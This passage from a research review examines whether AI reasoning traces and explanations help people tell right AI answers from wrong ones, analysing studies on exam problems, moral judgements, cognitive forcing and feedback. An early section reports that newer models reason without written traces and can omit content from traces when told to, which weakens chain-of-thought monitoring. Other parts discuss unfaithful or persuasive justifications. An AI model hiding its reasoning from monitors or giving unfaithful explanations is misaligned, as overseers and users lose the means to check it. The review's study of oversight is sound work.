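An explanation can help predict a model's behavior without being faithful, because it may cite a feature that is merely correlated with the one the model used. Mayne and colleagues took their similar cases from real datasets, which makes the cases realistic but preserves such correlations. The predictors were also AI models, so the study doesn't show that people could use the explanations equally well.

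### Hard problems solved without written reasoning

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down first, which weakens the case for treating a trace as an account of how they reached an answer. The UK AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and concluded that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

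The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving something out of a trace when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up for tens of thousands of words. It gives no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture make it better at reasoning without writing a trace. They expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

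Assessing a loan application probably takes less reasoning than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A recent model might therefore decide to refuse the loan before it writes any reasoning, and the trace could be closer to a justification for a decision already made.

### An experiment with exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested how these kinds of text affect people's ability to judge whether an answer is correct. They used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter, but they usually couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight of the AI's answers, four of which were correct, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

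The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** participants saw the problem and an answer from DeepSeek R1.
- **Trace:** they also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- **Summary:** they saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **Supporting argument:** they saw an argument for the answer, written by DeepSeek V3.
- **Arguments on both sides:** they saw V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

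V3 did not see how R1 had reached its answers. For the supporting arguments, the researchers told V3 to explain why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Those rates determine d' (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias, where lower values mean greater readiness to accept). The researchers call the share of accepted answers that were wrong "false trust".

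| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | d' | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Supporting argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
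| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The gap between the two rates was as large as with arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues still conclude that traces and supporting arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't support this, because traces that only persuaded people would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

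The two conditions differ mainly in acceptance bias. Traces made people more willing to accept answers than they were when shown the answer alone, while arguments on both sides left their willingness about the same. Which condition is better depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, the AI was right half the time, and people in both groups judged about 60% of answers correctly. If their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers each stayed the same but the AI were right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with arguments on both sides. If the AI were right 20% of the time, the figures would be about 52% and 56%.

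Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, although the paper's introduction states that traces and supporting arguments significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. They attribute this finding to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but that can't explain the difference between conditions because they assigned participants to conditions at random.

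False trust is also hard to compare across studies because it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, false trust in the answer-only condition would have fallen from 47% to about 9%, even though people would have been no better at spotting errors.

### How certain the exam results are

Each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so all are quite uncertain. For wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 63% with traces and 37% to 57% with arguments on both sides. The gap's increase from 6 points to 21 could also be partly due to chance. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the increase between about −4 and 34 points for traces, and the range for arguments on both sides is almost the same. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish that either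 improves discrimination, and it gives no reason to credit only one with an improvement.

The paper's statistical tests support this reading. Reasoning traces did not differ significantly from arguments on both sides in their effect on the accuracy of people's judgements (p = 0.93), or on their acceptance of right answers (p = 0.07) or wrong ones (p = 0.14).

In one test, people judged significantly more accurately when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw the answer alone (p = 0.03). However, when Palod and colleagues compared the percentages directly, the difference of 7.3 points had an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The clearest result is that people were more likely to accept wrong answers with a supporting argument than with arguments on both sides (p = 0.02), although the interval for a simpler measure of this difference also includes zero.

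### Traces that people found unhelpful

Participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They found supporting arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and traces in only 56.5%, even though R1 produced the traces on the way to its answers and V3 wrote the supporting arguments without access to R1's reasoning. People's sense of understanding how a model reached its answer is apparently a poor guide to whether the text they read came from that process.

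These ratings also help explain why traces seemed to improve discrimination. It is possible to work out from the published percentages how often people accepted answers in each case:

| Did the trace help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, which fits fairly well with the conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. When they found a trace unhelpful, they rejected most wrong answers and accepted about half of the right ones. Perhaps a confused or rambling trace gave them a useful warning. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

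A tidier text could remove this warning. The summary condition is the closest to what users of commercial systems see. Its gap of 15 points is smaller than the 21 points for full traces, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues suggest that arguments on both sides are most useful to people who are unsure whether they could solve a problem. Their accuracy was 64.0% with arguments on both sides, 61.7% with traces and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was slightly higher with traces than with arguments on both sides (58.9% against 56.7%). A loan officer is perhaps closer to the unsure group, having some idea of what a sound decision looks like but no way to confirm it. But differences this small between parts of the sample are only suggestive.

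The published results are about the correctness of single answers, so they don't show whether traces make a system seem more mature. Palod and colleagues do cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw each answer on its own rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine explanations.

### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

A faulty explanation can help people only if they notice the fault. Park, Deng and colleagues tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning.

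The researchers began with reasoning that two people had checked for errors. They left some of it intact and introduced one of three faults into the rest. An *omission* skipped an important step, a *contradiction* conflicted with another part of the reasoning, and a *hallucination* added a detail that was not in the picture or the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The trust rating is a reasonable stand-in for perceived maturity, although it covers only moral judgements.

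| Reasoning | Said it had an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and hallucinations but missed about 60% of omissions. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to know what should be there, while a contradiction is visible in the text. Six AI models that checked the same reasoning also did worst on omissions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating.

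This result is a reason to doubt that users will notice unfaithful explanations, because leaving out what mattered is one of the main ways an explanation can be unfaithful. Participants also had an easier task than a loan officer would, since they could compare the reasoning with the picture.

Park and colleagues' description of trust as "decoupled" from scrutiny seems too strong. Trust fell by almost a full point when the reasoning contained a contradiction, and by slightly more when it contained a hallucination. People who noticed an added fault gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it, so their trust seems to have responded to the faults they saw. However, people were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and those who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors.

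Trust was more closely related to agreement with the verdict (correlation 0.82) than to finding errors (−0.45). Someone who shares the AI's moral opinion may have little reason to examine its argument. The study can't show whether people accepted wrong answers, because people can reasonably disagree about many of the verdicts.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding phrases such as "without doubt" or "might". People reported an error in the reasoning 50.4% of the time when the tone was cautious, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The confident tone significantly reduced these reports but had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

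Park and colleagues interpret this as reduced scrutiny. But the percentages for tone appear to include reasoning with no added fault, because their average is well below the 58% of added faults that people found. Some of the decline could come from fewer false alarms, so a confident tone may have made people generally less willing to report errors rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Park and colleagues do note that the effect was strongest for omissions, where people had the least evidence.

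### Inconsistencies and sources

Noticing contradictions can protect people from wrong answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people to think aloud while using a language model's answers. Explanations, inconsistencies within them, and links to sources all affected whether people relied on an answer.

In the researchers' follow-up experiment, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones, but inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. This fits the exam results, in which people were more sceptical when a trace did not help them. The experiment also suggests that if a developer removes the contradictions from a model's explanations without making its answers more accurate, users lose one of the few signs of error that they reliably notice.

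Links to sources were more useful than explanations because they increased people's reliance on right answers and reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Unlike a rationale, a source lets users check an answer against something other than the model's own text.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also found that information about sources can help people choose the better answer. They showed participants pairs of answers to the same question, one of which was objectively better, and asked which they trusted more. Participants then saw the same pairs with notes on where the information came from, whether each claim had a source or what the answer left out. Out of 300 comparisons, participants preferred the better answer in 84 without the notes and 165 with them.

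That is a large improvement, but the notes made the choice fairly easy. For some of the worse answers, they stated outright that the answer had no traceable origin. All the notes were also true, whereas an explanation that a language model writes about itself may be false. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Every comparison with notes came straight after the same comparison without them, so seeing the answers a second time may have contributed to the improvement.

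Participants valued sources mainly for factual questions, and several dismissed them when a question was a matter of opinion.

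## Ways to make trust follow correctness

A loan officer reads a recommendation and its explanation, thinks about them, decides, and sometimes learns later how the loan turned out. Researchers have tried to help people at each of these steps. Most hoped to reduce over-reliance, but an officer who distrusts every recommendation will also follow fewer wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis use a stricter standard, *appropriate reliance*, which means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. To meet this standard, a remedy must lower acceptance of wrong answers by clearly more than it lowers acceptance of right ones.

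### Explanations that let people check an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI answers that there is a way through a maze and marks a path. Finding a path may mean trying every turn, but checking one only means following it and looking for walls. Many mathematical problems also have answers that are easier to check than to find. It can take extremely long to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

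A valid path through the maze confirms that there is a way out. If the marked path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way out. How much a valid path shows also depends on the question. If the AI answers that exit B is the nearest of three exits, a path to B does very little to show that B is the nearest. Fok and Weld suggest that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, although people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

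An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. The AI might have found its answer by another method, and the marked path would be just as easy to check. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how it will perform on new data, but these tasks concern the system rather than a single decision.

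To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In all five results where they did, people working with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with AI also did better when they saw just its answers and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

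People also have to find checking the AI's answers worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how checkable evidence affects people's judgments of a language model's answers. Participants judged details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants were given the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer, or an explanation written by a language model. People with the passages worked faster than people with the full article and judged the answers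 about as accurately. People with the explanations were also fast, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

The comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Some evidence also suggested that the full article was better for complex answers. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that links to sources increase reliance on right answers and reduce it on wrong ones.

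Rewording an explanation does not seem to be enough to make trust follow correctness. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) rewrote language models' justifications and measured how well readers, mostly other AI models, could then judge the answers. Adding outside information helped, but changing the style or adding suitable expressions of confidence did not. The outside information came from a fact-check for factual questions, and from comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem for mathematics. In a small test of ordinary justifications, 19 students judged 80.9% of mathematics answers correctly with a justification and 83.6% without one.

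### Tasks that allow no check

A loan application cannot show for certain whether the applicant will repay, since anyone can lose a job. Fok and Weld imagine two identical applications that receive the same recommendation, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation could lead a loan officer to accept one recommendation and reject the other, because the applications are the same. The task therefore limits how well anyone can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

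Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, which they call *strategy-graded* reliance. They object to the usual *outcome-graded* standard, under which people should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

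But an officer who follows the AI only because of its record can't do better than the AI alone. To do better, the officer has to recognize the kinds of cases where the AI is weak. Fok and Weld compare this to how experienced photographers usually leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow.

### Making people think before they accept

A checkable explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to stop and think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

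Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence level. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives averages for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
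| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without any AI. Accuracy over all the questions barely changed, which suggests that forcing also made people miss some right answers. From the published averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Acceptance of wrong suggestions fell more, by 16 points, so people probably got a little better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d' rises from roughly 0.2 to 0.5). The benefit was less clear for the whole decision, including the replacement. People followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, which was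 not a significant difference.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But average trust was only slightly lower with forcing than without (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), and neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

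Later studies that had people decide before seeing the AI's answer found mixed results. In the 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, deciding first made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. Some chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong suggestions 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw an ordinary explanation immediately. Those who chose first also felt less competent and less connected to the AI. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking first.

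The same experiment suggests that teaching people the task is a slower way to improve their judgement. Before deciding, some participants read why the AI's choice was better than the one a typical person would make. When they later worked without AI, they chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had never had AI help. Knowing the task better should help people spot errors, but while these participants were learning, they followed wrong suggestions as often as the others did.

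The question a system asks users may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't add mental effort, but users thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed.

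### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be good or bad.

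One group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it. Another saw colours marking words to which the model had given a low probability. A third read the model's reasoning without its final answer. The table covers logic questions on which the person and the model disagreed at first. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas.

| Advice shown with | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
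|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people seemed to accept right advice less often too. Only the reminder significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted, as rates (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because the result was one of several comparisons and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the beans. The ratio can also rise just because people become more cautious. If acceptance falls from 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones to 30% and 15%, the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.0, but d' stays at about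 0.5.

In the bean task, withholding the model's final number made participants more cautious but no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. Acceptance, counted as any movement towards the advice, fell from 91% to 67% for helpful advice and from 85% to 57% for unhelpful advice, while d' was about 0.3 with or without the number. Participants had to finish the model's calculation to learn what it recommended, and some may have decided that this wasn't worth the trouble.

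Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A low probability means that the model might easily have written a different word, but the statement may still be true. Bo and colleagues add that a permanent reminder may stop working once people get used to it.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested explanations that changed with the user's current trust in the AI. Participants solved 30 problems each. For each one, they decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the right answer. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, which is a judgement of the system. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from descriptions of symptoms.

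Trust in the system affected whether people accepted its next answer. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

The researchers therefore gave reasons supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Giving the same reasons all the time was less helpful and sometimes did harm. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

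These experiments used a simulated AI. The researchers then tested a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group:

| | Same advice throughout | Reasons matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The remedy seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as correcting extreme attitudes. Across low- and high-trust moments combined, the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. Moderating people's willingness to accept answers would not by itself widen the gap that much. However, the explanations may have changed whose trust became low or high, so the people in the two columns may not be similar.

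The method would be difficult to use at a bank. It needs a new trust rating after every case. Participants could base their ratings on the right answer, but a loan officer rarely learns it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions instead, but none of their methods reliably identified low or high trust. High trust in an AI may also be justified.

### Feedback on outcomes

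People who find out which answers were right can learn when to follow an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies to see whether such feedback affected *synergy*, which is how much better people with AI performed than the better of the two alone. People who accept every answer can do no better than the AI, so positive synergy requires some ability to tell when to follow it.

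In studies with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48 worse). In studies with both explanations and feedback, they did an estimated 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. The estimated difference between these two kinds of study was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn how to judge the AI's reliability from its explanations.

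This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Only ten included feedback, and those ten may have had easier tasks, better-paid participants or an AI whose errors were more obvious. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for other features of the studies, and the direction of the result held each time, but they could only account for recorded features. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

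Feedback does not guarantee that trust will follow correctness either. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more wrong answers even when they got feedback. A loan officer would also get feedback only on approved loans.

### Showing the system and the answer separately

A designer could give the loan officer different information for each judgement. The table shows an example, in which the weakness and the confidence figure are invented.

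| What the officer sees | Question it helps to answer | Tested with users? |
|---|---|---|
| "Right on 83% of 123 test applications" | Is the system fit to use? | Partly |
| "Less accurate for self-employed applicants" | Is the system fit to use? | Partly |
| The payslip, next to the income the model used | Is this recommendation right? | Yes, for answers drawn from documents |
| "Right on about 65% of applications like this one" | Is this recommendation right? | Yes, with mixed results |
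| All four, with the two questions kept apart | Both | No |

Figures for tested accuracy affect trust, though apparently less than the performance people see for themselves. There is less evidence about the effect of telling people a model's known limits. Explaining a sales model's large errors helped people understand the errors but did not change their support for using the model. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a control task. Known limits can also help an officer judge a single answer if the officer can see that they apply. The 83% figure on its own is only a reason to accept every answer, but an officer who also knows that the model is weak on self-employed applicants has a reason to check their files more closely.

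The payslip would reveal only a misread income. An interval counterfactual could add how near the application is to the model's threshold for approval.

A sign of certainty is useful only if the AI is right more often when the sign appears. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants could see whether an AI's assessment of a car's photographs matched its assessment of the car's specifications. They followed the AI more often when the two agreed, although it was right 75% of the time in both cases. A bank should therefore check a confidence figure against past outcomes before showing it.

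To test the whole display, researchers would have to vary the system's quality and the correctness of individual answers separately. They would then ask each participant whether to deploy the system and record which answers that participant accepted.
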